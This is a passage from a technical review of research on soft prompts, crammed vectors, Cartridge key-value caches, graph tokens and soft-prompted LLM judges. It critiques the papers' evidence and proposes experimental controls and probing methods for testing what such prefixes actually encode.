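The 99% figure comes from teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token after the correct preceding tokens, even if it would have got some of them wrong. In real generation, the model continues from its own output. *Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found that the remaining errors cluster at the first two tokens, where they do the most harm. In one set of runs on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy was 99.1% under teacher forcing, but only 0.4% of tokens matched when the model generated the text by itself. The match rate in generation varied widely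 between sets of runs and reached 40% in one.

Their alternative is to build the text up gradually. They train the vector until the model reproduces the first token, then add the second token and continue training the same vector. They keep adding tokens until the model can no longer reproduce every token within a fixed number of training steps. On average, Llama-3.1-8B reached 1,438 tokens and Pythia-1.4B reached 430.

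Tarasov and colleagues present this as a guarantee of perfect generation, but they report in their appendix that only about 68–70% of tokens matched for these two models. Training stops as soon as the correct token scores slightly higher than the next-best token. Generation adds up the same numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can put the other token ahead. Requiring a larger margin during training largely solves the problem but reduces capacity. In one version, Llama-3.1-8B generated every text perfectly, but the texts averaged only 700 tokens.

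How many tokens a vector can hold also depends on the model that reads it. Tarasov and colleagues cut Llama-3.1-8B down to its first few layers and briefly retrained what was left. One layer could reproduce 97 tokens from a vector, two layers 184 and four layers 400. In SmolLM2-1.7B, they instead replaced the trained transformer layers with random ones and kept the embeddings and the output layer. The model could still reproduce 148 tokens, compared with 335 when intact. Reproducing a text therefore requires much less than understanding it. These vectors can exploit the computations of untrained layers, as did the soft prompts that made untrained networks predict coin flips.

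### A trigger or a store

With all weights fixed, changing the vector changes the text the model produces, so the model is reading out the vector. When that text is a random sequence of words, its content can only have come from the vector. But the vector may only make the model produce one particular sequence from its first word, without letting it retrieve an individual fact on its own.

Suppose the text is "Anna works in Leeds. Boris works in York." Given a trigger, the model can recite both sentences, and it could then answer questions about them by reading its own recitation. Given a store, it can answer "Where does Boris work?" immediately. Three tests separate the two:

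- **Questions about parts.** Put the question straight after the vector and don't let the model recite first. A model with a store should answer "York".
- **Edits.** Change York to Hull in the text and train a new vector. The answer about Boris should change and the answer about Anna should not. It is better to compare answers than vectors, because two vectors for the same text can be far apart anyway.
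- **Paraphrase.** Measure how likely the model finds "Boris has a job in York". A store should make this more likely, while a trigger may help only with the original wording.

Tarasov and colleagues came closest to the first test. They used HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. SmolLM2-1.7B scored 52.4% with the passage and 34.6% when a crammed vector replaced it. Guessing would give 25%, but a model might beat that just by preferring endings that sound natural. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the scores were 68.7% and 30.9%.

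These results favour the trigger explanation, but a vector could contain the whole passage and still fail this test. Training optimised the vector to make the passage's first word come next, while the test requires the ending.

The vectors also hurt performance when the model didn't need them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9% on HellaSwag with the passage alone and 40.8% with both the passage and its crammed vector. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, it scored 63.2% without a vector. When Tarasov and colleagues added a vector for the worked examples in the prompt, the score fell to 48.1%. When the vector also covered the question, the model gave no valid answers. Adding a random vector barely changed the score (62.7%), so the damage comes from what training put into the vector.

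To find where the vector lowers the HellaSwag score, they stopped the rest of the input from attending to it in selected layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Blocking this attention in the first several layers restored the normal score, but the model could no longer reconstruct the text. Blocking it in the late layers, where the vector receives the most attention, changed little. The vector therefore seems to produce the text and disrupt other tasks through the same early layers.

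The vectors do not seem to share a code either. Tarasov and colleagues restricted the vectors for 50 texts to one 256-dimensional subspace, which they trained along with the vectors, and SmolLM2-1.7B reproduced 742 tokens on average. When they kept that subspace fixed and trained vectors within it for 50 new texts, the average fell to 8.7. Fixing the subspace leaves fewer numbers to train, which must account for some of the drop. But if the subspace had captured a general way of writing text into a vector, the model should have reproduced much more of the new texts.

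They conclude that cramming works by brittle steering rather than by encoding information that the model can use flexibly. "Steering" is slightly misleading, because the vector does supply the specific text. The evidence better supports their claim that the model cannot use this information for much besides recitation.

### Cartridges

Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, trained prefixes that a model can query. When a model reads a document, it stores the keys and values of every token in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. For a long document, this cache takes up a lot of memory. A Cartridge is a much smaller cache that replaces it, trained by a form of prefix-tuning.

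They first trained caches on the document's text with ordinary next-token prediction, much as in cramming. These caches memorised the text almost perfectly with 107 times less memory than the full cache, but the model did poorly on other kinds of questions about the document. The architecture was already suitable, so the problem was the training.

Their solution, self-study, has the model write its own training questions. It receives a chunk of the document, between 512 and 4,096 tokens long, and a general instruction to ask a question, request a summary, restructure the information, think of a practical use or be creative. A second copy of the model, which also sees the chunk, answers. Training then adjusts the cache $Z$ to minimise

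$$\sum_{(x,\tilde c)}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(F(\cdot\mid \tilde c, x_{<i})\,\Big\|\,F_Z(\cdot\mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

where $\tilde c$ is the chunk and $x$ is the conversation about it. At each token, the loss compares the predictions of the model that sees the chunk with those of the same model when it sees only the cache. The cache therefore learns to reproduce the effect of having the document available, rather than the document's wording.

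This loss improved results on MTOB, which tests translation from Kalamang, a language with few speakers, using a grammar book. Training on the same synthetic conversations gave a translation score of 24.9 with next-token prediction and 33.5 with the comparison of predictions.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested the caches on questions not used in training. On LongHealth, which asks multiple-choice questions about the medical records of fictional patients, the model did as well with a cache up to 10 times smaller as it did with the full records in its context. On QASPER, which asks about research papers, the cache could be up to 100 times smaller. The average reduction across their benchmarks was 38.6 times, while other compression methods lost quality at a factor of two. For the translation benchmark MTOB, they compressed a grammar book of 484,000 tokens, almost four times what Llama-8B can read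 at once. The model translated as well with this cache as it did with a 60,000-token selection that the benchmark's makers had prepared by hand.

Existing skills alone can't explain these results, because the patients are fictional and a model could have learned their records only from the benchmark. The questions also ask about parts of the document in new words, so these caches pass two of the tests that distinguish a store from a trigger. The caches also avoid the side effects of crammed vectors. On MMLU, whose questions are unrelated to the document, accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the cache grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes. With LoRA instead of the cache, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 45.3% over a similar range of sizes.

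Training a cache of this quality for Llama-8B takes about half an hour on eight high-end processors, so it is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same document. The result also depends heavily on the cache's initial values. On LongHealth, caches initialized with random vectors scored 29.9%, compared with 51.3% for those initialized with the keys and values of random tokens and 55.3% for those initialized with the document's opening tokens.

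### What the keys and the values do

Diaz (2025), in *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, found that a Cartridge's keys barely move during training. From one checkpoint to the next, the values often rotated ten times as much as the keys. Diaz proposes that the keys act as general-purpose routers, which caches for different documents can share, and that the values carry the document's content.

To test this, Diaz trained one cache on LongHealth and another on either a financial report or a research paper. He then replaced the LongHealth cache's keys with the other cache's, kept the LongHealth values, and asked 200 LongHealth questions. Each question has five options, so guessing would give about 40 correct answers. The last column is a calculation of the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated.

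| Model | Correct with own keys | Correct with exchanged keys | Correct both times | Expected overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

Total accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7 percentage points. Diaz reads this as evidence that the keys are transferable, and the exchanged caches also did better than no cache. But many individual answers changed. Llama 3.1 8B lost 42 of its 76 correct answers and gained 34 new ones. Some of this change must be luck, because the model was probably guessing on many questions, but it is still hard to reconcile with the idea that exchanged keys retrieve the same facts.

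Diaz reports that the overlap is statistically significant for all three models. This is weaker evidence of shared content than it seems, because a model would tend to answer the easier questions correctly with either cache, even if the two caches had no content in common.

Another reason the exchange did so little harm is that both caches started from the keys and values of the same Wikipedia article. Their keys barely changed during training, so the exchange replaced one set of keys with a very similar one. These caches were also trained for only about a sixth to a quarter as long as Eyuboglu and colleagues' best caches.

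The experiment supports the weaker claim that a cache can learn a document without reorganising its keys much. It also shows that a Cartridge can work without starting from a piece of its own document, since this one started from an article about gradients. Testing whether the values carry the content would require the opposite swap, keeping the keys fixed and putting in another patient's values. If the values do carry the content, the answers should match the other patient's record.

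### Several caches at once

When each document in a collection has its own cache, the model has to find the right one. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of separately trained caches, each for a different company's annual report. On questions that needed both reports, the model assigned the correct answers a higher probability with the joined caches than with only one cache or a shortened version of the text.

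Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026), in *Cartridges at Scale*, found that this fails with larger numbers of caches. They trained a separate cache for each of 20 LongHealth patients, each a twentieth as long as the patient's record. With only the relevant patient's cache loaded, Qwen3-8B answered 73.6% of questions correctly. With all 20 loaded, it answered 26.0% correctly, which was worse than the 37.5% it achieved with no patient information.

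The fix is to train the caches with other caches present. In one training example out of four, the model sees the relevant cache together with a random selection of others, and is still trained to give the answer it would give from the relevant text alone. Accuracy with all 20 caches loaded then rose to 77.8%, close to the 79.0% with only the right one loaded. Changing the order of the caches made no difference. When training used up to 10 extra caches instead of 20, accuracy with all of them loaded was only 56.4%, so the fix seems to depend on training with about as many caches as will be loaded in use.

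Hardalov and colleagues then loaded random subsets of the jointly trained caches. Accuracy was between 78% and 87% on questions about patients whose caches were present, and between 27% and 31% on questions about the others. This comes closest to an edit among the experiments described here, because removing one patient's cache takes away the answers about that patient and leaves the rest intact. But the unit removed is a whole medical record, and the experiment did not test whether changing a single dosage within a cache would affect only the questions about that dosage.

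How far a document can be compressed depends on the questions asked about it. On LongHealth, accuracy fell only from 81.1% to 77.3% as compression increased from 2-fold to 100-fold. On FinQA, which requires calculations from the figures in company reports, it fell from 62.7% to 23.0%, compared with 66.8% for the model with the report in its context. The two benchmarks aren't quite comparable, because FinQA's documents average about 1,000 tokens, so 100-fold compression leaves only about 10 positions, while a LongHealth record keeps more than 100. LongHealth's multiple-choice questions also require less precise information than FinQA's calculations.

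Lack of raw capacity probably doesn't explain the drop on FinQA. Tarasov and colleagues got Qwen3-8B, the model that Hardalov and colleagues used, to reproduce 774 tokens of book text from a single input vector. Financial tables are less predictable than novels, but ten positions with their own keys and values in every layer contain far more numbers than one vector. Storing figures so that the model can look them up and calculate with them seems much harder than storing them for recitation.

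### Gist tokens and prompt length

Both cramming and Cartridges need a separate training run for every text. Gist tokens, which Mu, Li and Goodman introduced in 2023, avoid this by fine-tuning the language model to compress any prompt into a few tokens. During training, an attention mask stops later tokens from attending to the prompt directly, so they can use its content only through the gist tokens. Kuratov and colleagues cite compression of up to 26 times with a minor loss in performance. But fine-tuning changes the model as well as the prefix, so the success of gist tokens does not show that a frozen model could read them.

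The length of a soft prompt can also measure how much one has to specify to obtain a behaviour. If two vectors are enough to make a model check its work, the model presumably already had most of what it needed. Cramming gives this idea some support, because a vector's limited capacity is used for what the model would not have predicted without it. Tarasov and colleagues found the same pattern for individual tokens: the lower the probability a model assigned to a token, the more training steps it took to encode that token in the vector, with rank correlations between 0.44 and 0.59 in four models.

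The number of vectors is a crude measure of how much content a prompt holds, since a single vector for Llama-3.1-8B can supply almost 5,000 bits. If a behaviour needs only one vector, that vector could be selecting among skills the model already has or storing a long list of specific answers. Testing the prompt on new inputs helps to tell these apart, since a memorised list would not carry over.

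The shortest prompt found so far is only an upper limit on the length needed, because better training might find a shorter one. Tarasov and colleagues raised the capacity of a vector for Pythia-1.4B from 188 to 558 tokens just by changing the learning rate. For SmolLM2-1.7B, training the vector within a 256-dimensional subspace fitted to each text raised capacity from 335 to 957 tokens. Prompt lengths can therefore be meaningfully compared between behaviours only if the training was equally thorough for each.

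## Why can a high task score fail to show that structure was recovered?

Cartridges are good evidence of stored content partly because the model had no other way to learn what was in the medical records. Benchmarks for graph tokens rarely rule out other ways to get the answer, so a system can score well on them without recovering a single edge from its tokens. This can happen for at least five reasons, and each needs its own control.

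| What can produce the score | Control that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The text in the prompt already contains the answer | Keep the text and replace the graph token with a soft prompt, or corrupt the graph and leave the text alone |
| The graph encoder solves the task by itself | Score the encoder without the language model, or train a linear classifier on the tokens |
| Some answers are much more common than others | Give the most common answer to every question of the same kind |
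| The prefix teaches the task or the answer format | Change the instruction, or correct the format without a prefix |
| Extra trainable parameters help by themselves | Train the same projector on a constant input |

### Text alone and graph alone

In *A Graph Talks, But Who's Listening?*, Petkar and colleagues applied the text and encoder controls to six datasets. Each dataset is a graph whose nodes carry text, and the task is to assign a node to a category, for example a research paper to its field. They trained two kinds of graph-token model, GraphToken and TEA-GLM, which both put graph tokens before the node's own text. The text-only baseline replaces the ten graph tokens with a soft prompt of ten vectors. The graph-only baselines are graph neural networks without a language model.

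The table shows accuracy in per cent for one such network, GraphSAGE, and for the language model Llama3-8B with either GraphToken's tokens or a soft prompt.

| Dataset | Graph network alone | Graph tokens and text | Soft prompt and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arxiv | 73.00 | 75.49 | 76.03 |
| History | 83.24 | 85.91 | 84.99 |
| Computers | 93.11 | 76.13 | 74.34 |
| Photo | 96.54 | 76.61 | 74.90 |
| Cora | 87.31 | 86.72 | 28.69 |
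| CiteSeer | 72.26 | 53.23 | 18.21 |

On Arxiv, a collection of computer science papers, the model did as well with a constant soft prompt as with graph tokens. The title and abstract were enough, so a score of 75.49% is not evidence that the model recovered any citations. On Cora, which also consists of research papers, the model did badly with the soft prompt, and the graph network alone matched the full system. Petkar and colleagues conclude that text is sufficient for the first four datasets and structure for the last two, so none of the six datasets tests whether a model can combine text and structure.

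They are right that these scores don't show that text and structure were combined, but their division of the datasets is doubtful. In *Revisiting Graph-Tokenizing Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-3.5 classified 67% of Cora papers correctly from a written prompt, without training, and GPT-4o classified 70% correctly. These are different models from Llama3-8B, but a paper's category can evidently be predicted from its text much better than a score of 28.69% suggests.

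The soft prompts may have had too little training. Petkar and colleagues trained each one for a single pass through the data, and Cora and CiteSeer are by far the smallest of the six datasets. They also counted an answer as correct only if it began with the right category name, so some answers may have been marked wrong because of their format.

The results on Computers and Photo don't fit the division either. Graph tokens and the soft prompt scored about the same there, but the graph network alone beat both by 17 to 22 points, so the text was not enough to match the best available result. The graph network trained for 1,000 passes and the graph-token model for one, so we can't tell whether the tokens lost the useful information, the language model failed to use it, or training stopped too early.

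Results on Cora also don't show that structure alone is sufficient. Petkar and colleagues say their graph networks rely only on the graph's connections, but the formulas in their appendix start from a feature vector for each node, and such features usually come from the node's text. Running the same network with all the edges removed would show how much the edges contribute.

Even when edges do contribute, the task may need very little structure. When Zhang and colleagues added the titles and labels of neighbouring papers to the prompt, GPT-3.5's average accuracy on Cora across ten rewordings rose from 68% to 81%. Linked papers tend to share a topic, so a token can improve accuracy by averaging over a paper's neighbours, without recording which paper cites which. Cora has seven categories, so identifying the right one takes at most 2.8 bits of information.

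### Corrupting the graph

A more direct control changes the edges and leaves the text and weights alone. Zhang and colleagues used an attack that could change as many edges at each node as the node already had. On PubMed, a set of medical papers, the accuracy of an ordinary graph network fell from 81% to 24%. The accuracy of LLaGA, which receives graph tokens but no node text, fell from 92% to 60%. GraphGPT and TEA-GLM, which receive each paper's text as well as graph tokens, stayed within half a point of their original scores of about 80%.

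Zhang and colleagues conclude that GraphGPT and TEA-GLM answer mainly from the text. The models could instead be using textual features inside the graph token, which the attack didn't alter. In either case, their scores on PubMed hardly depend on the edges. LLaGA's score clearly does, but the averaging over neighbours described above could still explain that.

### What the linear probe tested

If structure is sufficient on Cora and CiteSeer, the graph encoder may be solving the task alone. Petkar and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the graph tokens of the trained models. Its accuracy nearly matched that of the full models, with a correlation of $r = 0.9643$. They infer that the encoder captures everything the task requires and that the language model is only a compute-heavy decoder.

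Their description of the probe is inconsistent. The prose says that they passed the graph tokens through the language model and trained the classifier on the result. The equation is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_i\big(W\cdot\mathrm{flatten}(M_P(M_g(\mathcal G)))+b\big)_i,$$

where $M_g$ is the graph encoder, $M_P$ is the projector, and $W$ and $b$ are the classifier's weights. The language model doesn't appear in it. They also write that the setup excludes the language model's influence and that the classifier works directly on the projector's outputs, so the equation is probably correct. This matters because a probe on the projector's outputs tests what is available to the language model, while a probe on the language model's activations would test what it has kept or computed.

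The correlation is also weaker evidence than the similarity of the accuracies themselves. The full models scored between 82% and 87% on Cora and between 42% and 53% on CiteSeer. If the correlation pools the two datasets, any classifier that scored much lower on CiteSeer than on Cora would produce a high $r$. A classifier whose accuracy was always 20 points below the full model's would have a perfect correlation.

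The probe shows that a paper's category is easy to extract from its token. The large gap between graph tokens and a soft prompt on Cora suggests that the language model reads out the category, though the soft prompt was poorly trained, so the size of the gap is unreliable. Neither result shows that the token contains a citation graph.

### CLEGR

To test structure properly, Petkar and colleagues built CLEGR, a benchmark with 1,000 invented subway maps averaging about 27 stations and 28 connections each. Stations have properties such as their architecture and the music they play, and lines have a colour and a construction date. Because the maps are fictional, a language model can't have learned them in pretraining, and the test maps don't appear in the training set.

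Half of the maps come with 22,000 fact questions, such as what music plays at a given station. The other half come with 32,248 reasoning questions, such as how many stations are on the shortest route that avoids dirty stations, or whether a station lies on a loop.

On fact questions, the graph-token models and the language models with only a soft prompt scored close to the maximum. On reasoning questions, all of them did much worse, and GraphToken and TEA-GLM had little or no advantage over soft prompts. On maps about three times larger, accuracy fell by similar amounts for both kinds of model. G-Retriever did worse than the soft prompts, and Petkar and colleagues suspect that its retrieval step removed parts of the map needed to answer the questions.

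They conclude that these models fail to use their graph encoders for reasoning. However, every prompt also contained the graph as text, in a table of stations and a table of connections, and stated that these tables contained everything needed to answer the question. The model therefore had the same information whether the graph token was perfect or empty, so the tie could mean that the token was redundant rather than that the model could not read it.

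Redundancy is enough to explain the results on the fact questions, because a model that can look up a station's music in a table doesn't need a token. Transfer results support this explanation. Petkar and colleagues trained GraphToken with the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4 on subway facts, then tested it on fictional computer networks. It answered 99.5% of the fact questions correctly but only 40.3% of the reasoning questions. The model had apparently learned to look things up in a table, which works for any kind of network.

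The tie on reasoning questions is more informative because the scores left room for improvement, and a token that made shortest routes or loops easier to find should have raised them. When Petkar and colleagues trained and tested models on reasoning about the computer networks, Llama3-8B scored 48.2% with a soft prompt, 52.3% with GraphToken and 47.9% with TEA-GLM. The smaller model Phi-3 scored 46.4% with a soft prompt, 47.5% with GraphToken and 39.7% with TEA-GLM.

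Petkar and colleagues call the gains from graph tokens negligible, but GraphToken's four-point gain with Llama is about two to three times the standard deviation across training runs, so it may well be real. Overall, the results count against the claim that graph tokens make a graph much more usable than a table does. They don't show that a model couldn't read the connections from a token if the task required it.

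Testing that would require removing the table of connections, keeping the table of stations, and training both systems again. The soft-prompt model would then have to predict the connections without being given them, while the graph-token model could do better by reading them from the token. But retraining without the table changes what the system has to learn, as Di Francesco and colleagues point out. Success would show that a token can supply connections when nothing else does, but the original system might still not use the ones in its token.

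### Common answers

One of CLEGR's fact questions asks whether two stations are adjacent. A map with 27 stations has about 350 pairs of stations but only about 28 connections. If the two stations are chosen at random, a model could ignore the graph and still score about 92% by always answering "no". CLEGR avoids this by adding a second version of the question that always uses adjacent stations, which makes "yes" and "no" nearly equally common.

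On ExplaGraphs, always giving the more common answer scores 58.8%. Di Francesco and colleagues modified G-Retriever so that its single token differed clearly from graph to graph, and the modified model scored 57.76%. This is slightly below the baseline, so the score doesn't show that the model used the graph.

The question itself can also make some answers more likely. WebQSP, another of their benchmarks, consists of questions about a large graph of facts. One version of their system scored 69.90% on it, and 72.73% when they retrained it without any features describing the entities in the graph. The score rose even though the system's token had less information about the graph.

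A question about which language people speak somewhere already rules out most possible answers, and an encoder that sees the question can learn which of the remaining answers are common. Always guessing the most common answer overall is therefore too weak a baseline for benchmarks with such questions, and a model trained on the questions alone is a better one.

### Learning the task instead of the graph

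A graph token might also merely trigger the kind of answer that training rewarded. Zhang and colleagues tested six graph-token systems by keeping the tokens and changing the instructions. LLaGA averaged 84% with its original instruction and 82% when they reworded it, but fell to 14% with new but equivalent category names. When they asked for the least probable category, it still gave the correct one in about 97% of the cases it had originally got right. When they replaced the task with an irrelevant sentence about ducks organising a concert, LLaGA still named a category 97% of the time. The prompt still listed the categories, so this last response was somewhat reasonable.

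These failures show that the system learned to produce category names rather than to answer questions about a node, but they don't show that the tokens lack the necessary information. After Zhang and colleagues trained LLaGA further with reworded instructions and new category names, its accuracy with new names on Cora rose from 6% to 91%. The extra training may have changed the tokens too, but the information was clearly available from the graph and its text. The same training made LLaGA name an original category after every irrelevant sentence.

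On some of these tests, a high score is weaker evidence than a low one. Under the "least probable" instruction, an output fails only if it names the correct category and no other, so a blank answer passes. GraphGPT scored 75% on this test with an expanded version of Cora, although it had initially classified only 19% of the papers correctly.

Attention weights don't show whether structure was recovered either. Zhang and colleagues found that LLaGA and GraphGPT attend to graph tokens in early, middle and late layers. But *When Graph Tokens Sink* reports that a graph token can be prominent inside a language model without the model using the graph information.

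### Extra parameters

Petkar and colleagues matched the number of vectors but not the number of trainable parameters, which is larger for graph tokens because of the encoder and projector. This difference doesn't affect the conclusion about Arxiv, where the soft prompt did as well with fewer parameters. On Cora, however, we can't tell how much of the 58-point gap came from the graph and how much from a larger network that was easier to train in one pass.

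A constant-token control sends the same learned vector through the projector for every input, so the resulting token carries no information about any particular input. Di Francesco and colleagues found that a constant token matched or beat the token computed from the graph on G-Retriever's three benchmarks.

Petkar and colleagues have some evidence that graph tokens can act like soft prompts. They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure, to compare the model's activations at the positions of the graph tokens and the soft prompts. The activations were similar on datasets where the two methods had similar scores. But in their formula the soft prompt comes before the text, and each position attends only to earlier ones, so the soft prompt's activations are the same for every input. The similarity therefore can't reflect differences between individual graphs.

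### Soft-prompted judges

The same controls help test what a constant prefix has learned about a task. Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, trained soft prompts to make language models rate chatbot replies as people do. Three annotators had scored each reply from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation (how well the reply suited the customer). Janusko and colleagues trained a soft prompt of 32 vectors for each criterion on each of four frozen models, using 9,615 replies with the rounded average score as the target.

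Agreement here is Krippendorff's $\alpha$, which is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance and negative for systematic disagreement. With a written rubric as well as the soft prompt, agreement rose for all 12 combinations of model and rating. On toxicity, the smallest Qwen model's agreement rose from −0.754 to 0.735. These figures are slightly inflated because they use whichever of two prompt initialisations did better on the test set.

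Llama 3.1 8B evidently already had much information about toxicity and needed help with the scale, so a gain this large doesn't show that the soft prompt taught the model what toxicity is. On this scale, 5 means not toxic at all, and the model partly used it backwards. Its $\alpha$ for toxicity was −0.539, and reversing its scores, without any training, raised this to 0.391. The soft prompt reached about 0.75, so the reversal alone accounts for roughly 70% of the gain. Replacing the short rubric with the annotators' longer guidelines raised agreement to 0.644.

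Answer frequencies affect these results too. Janusko and colleagues report that, for most of the tuned models, ratings were within one point of the human rating over 94% of the time. Since most toxicity ratings were 4 or 5, a judge that always answered 4 would do nearly as well by that measure. Krippendorff's $\alpha$ corrects for answer frequencies, so it is better evidence that the soft prompts learned more than the usual rating.

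To test whether adding any vectors would help, Janusko and colleagues put 32 random, untrained vectors in front of the rubric. In one version, they scaled the vectors to the average length of the model's word embeddings. Random vectors sometimes improved the worst judges, possibly by disrupting their tendency to give nearly every reply the same score. But results varied widely from one random set to another, and trained prompts did better in every case except bias ratings by Llama 3.2 1B when the soft prompt started from random values.

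They then removed the written rubric during both training and testing, so that only the soft prompt could convey what to rate. For Qwen 3.5 9B, agreement rose slightly on all three ratings, by 0.028 to 0.082. For Llama 3.1 8B, it fell on all three, including from 0.752 to 0.583 on toxicity. A soft prompt can therefore replace a rubric, but how well this works depends on the model.

The small gains for Qwen may come from how Janusko and colleagues collected the answers. Without a rubric specifying a numeric answer, they took whichever digit from 1 to 5 had the highest probability, even if another token was more probable. This guarantees a valid answer, so the experiment doesn't test whether the soft prompt had also taught the model the output format. Using the same method with the rubric would make the comparison fair.

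For toxicity, Janusko and colleagues also tried the prompts on ToxiGen, a dataset of short texts with no customers or conversations. Agreement improved for all four models and reached 0.619 for Qwen 3.5 9B and 0.410 for Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that the prompts can't have learned only the answer frequencies of the original benchmark. That seems right, but the result doesn't show whether the prompts learned to recognize toxicity or only learned which end of the scale means "toxic". Learning the direction of the scale would be enough to improve a judge that had used it backwards, on any dataset scored in the same direction.

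Janusko and colleagues think a soft prompt mixes information about the task, the use of the scale and the annotators' habits, and they say their experiments don't justify calling it either task knowledge or annotator behaviour. Separating the two would require ratings of the same replies from groups of annotators with known differences, such as one group that avoids the ends of the scale. If prompts trained on each group's ratings produced the same ranking of the replies but different scores, the difference between the prompts would reflect the annotators' habits.

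## What can a probe trained on the prefix establish?

A probe tests what information can be extracted from the vectors without using the language model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes how this method flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers trained probes to extract properties such as sentence length or syntactic category from a layer's activations. The same method works on a prefix, but a probe's score means little unless we know how the experimenter split the data and what score a probe would reach without the information in question.

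### Probing graph tokens

A probe experiment on graph tokens has five steps.

1. Run each graph through the trained encoder and projector, with all weights fixed, and store the token.
2. Choose a property that one can compute from the graph, such as whether A and C are adjacent.
3. Divide the graphs, not the questions, into a fitting set and a test set.
4. Fit a linear map from token to property on the fitting set.
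5. Measure how well the map predicts the property on the test set, and compare this with the scores of control probes.

The third step is easy to get wrong. In CLEGR, the benchmark of invented subway maps, the fact questions come in sets of 44, each set about one map. If the token depends only on the map, all 44 examples contain the same vector. A random split by question would put almost every map in both the training and test sets, so a probe could succeed by memorizing each map's vector. Each map's examples should therefore stay in one set, as should all parts of a larger graph if the system retrieves a different part for each question.

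He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, measured how much such duplicates can matter. They tested whether a probe could identify categories, such as nouns for animals, from the vectors that a language model's output layer uses for individual words. With a random split, 37% of the positive test examples had a variant of the same word in the fitting set, as with "dog" and "Dog". When they kept variants on the same side of the split, median accuracy fell from 0.874 to 0.841, where 0.5 is chance. One category fell to 0.500, so its earlier score had come from the duplicates.

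Di Francesco and colleagues probed graph tokens for a whole description instead of a single property. A frozen text encoder turned each graph's written list of nodes and edges into a vector, and the probe had to predict that vector from the graph token. They used ridge regression, which is ordinary linear regression with a penalty on large weights:

$$W^\star=\big(\tilde T^\top\tilde T+\alpha I\big)^{-1}\tilde T^\top Y.$$

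Each row of $\tilde T$ is a token from the fitting half with a 1 appended, each row of $Y$ is the matching description vector, and $\alpha$, here 1,000, sets the penalty strength. In terms of V-information, this restricts the predictors to linear ones.

A linear probe can still memorise. On ExplaGraphs, the half of the data used for fitting has 277 tokens of 4,096 numbers each. With so many more weights than examples, a linear map without a penalty can usually fit any targets perfectly, even random ones. Only the score on held-out graphs can therefore show whether the probe has done more than memorise.

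Di Francesco and colleagues scored the probe by retrieval. For each held-out graph, they ranked all the held-out descriptions by similarity to the probe's prediction and recorded the rank of the correct one. Suppose there are five held-out graphs. If the prediction for the third graph is closest to the fifth graph's description and second closest to the third's, the rank is 2. If the five ranks are 1, 1, 2, 1 and 4, the median is 1. A constant token produces the same prediction for every graph, so the descriptions are always ranked in the same order. The correct descriptions therefore take each rank from 1 to 5 once, and the median is 3.

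By the same reasoning, a token that is the same for every graph has a median rank of 139 among the 277 held-out graphs of ExplaGraphs. G-Retriever's own tokens also had a median rank of 139. Di Francesco and colleagues then built a version whose tokens differ clearly from graph to graph. Its median rank was 41, which means that the correct description was in the top 15% for half the graphs.

This shows that the new tokens carry information about the graph, but not that they carry its edges. The description vector captures the gist of a text, which the names of the graph's concepts may be enough to predict. Similarly, in one variant the encoder never received the question, yet a probe still placed the correct question at a median rank of 84, presumably because the question was about the same subject as the graph. A test of structure has to remove this shortcut, for example by using graphs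 that share all their nodes and differ only in their edges.

### Probing constant prefixes

Each constant prefix is one example for the probe, even if it is a soft prompt of 32 vectors, because all the vectors belong to the same task. To probe for a property of documents, such as whether a medical record mentions diabetes, an experimenter has to train a separate prefix for each of many records. Training ten prefixes on the same record helps measure random variation, but all ten must go on the same side of the train/test split.

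This is expensive. At half an hour per Cartridge, 500 of them would take about 250 hours.

*SPoT* (Vu, Lester and colleagues, 2021) was an early study to use whole prompts as data, treating a soft prompt trained on a task as an embedding of that task. Tasks with similar prompts tended to transfer better to one another, so comparing prompts helped to choose which trained prompt to start from on a new task. This shows that prompts vary systematically with their tasks, but it does not identify what any one prompt contains, since similar prompts could reflect similar answer formats as easily as similar skills.

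Comparing prefixes may also fail when they do encode the content, because two vectors trained to encode the same text can be as far apart as vectors for different texts. A linear probe might find no common feature in the vectors for diabetic patients, even if the model could reproduce every record correctly from them. Initializing all the prefixes with the same values could help, because training might then leave them in comparable positions.

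### Controls

A high score on held-out sources can still have several explanations.

| Control | What the experimenter changes | Explanation that it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | Replaces the property with arbitrary labels | The probe memorises examples |
| Description length | Counts how much data the probe needs as well as its final accuracy | The probe learns the task largely by itself |
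| Untrained network | Gives the encoder and projector random weights | The architecture preserves the property without training |
| Constant token | Gives every source the same vector | Common answers, or a flaw in the test |
| Raw source features | Gives the probe the node features without the edges | Node names or text are enough |

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, introduced the first of these for properties of words. They gave each word a random label, the same in every context, and trained the probe to predict it. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising each word's label. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one. On part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were about as accurate as multilayer ones but more selective.

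This control can fail to measure memorisation when applied to graph tokens. In Hewitt and Liang's design, words from the fitting set appear again in the test set, so a probe can score well by memorising their labels. If each graph gets its own random label and no graph appears in both sets, no probe, however powerful, can beat chance on the test set. The control then detects only duplicate graphs left in both sets by mistake. To measure memorisation, one would have to assign the random labels to parts that recur across graphs, such as node names. Belinkov (2021) notes a similar difficulty in extending control tasks from words to whole sentences in the review *Probing Classifiers*.

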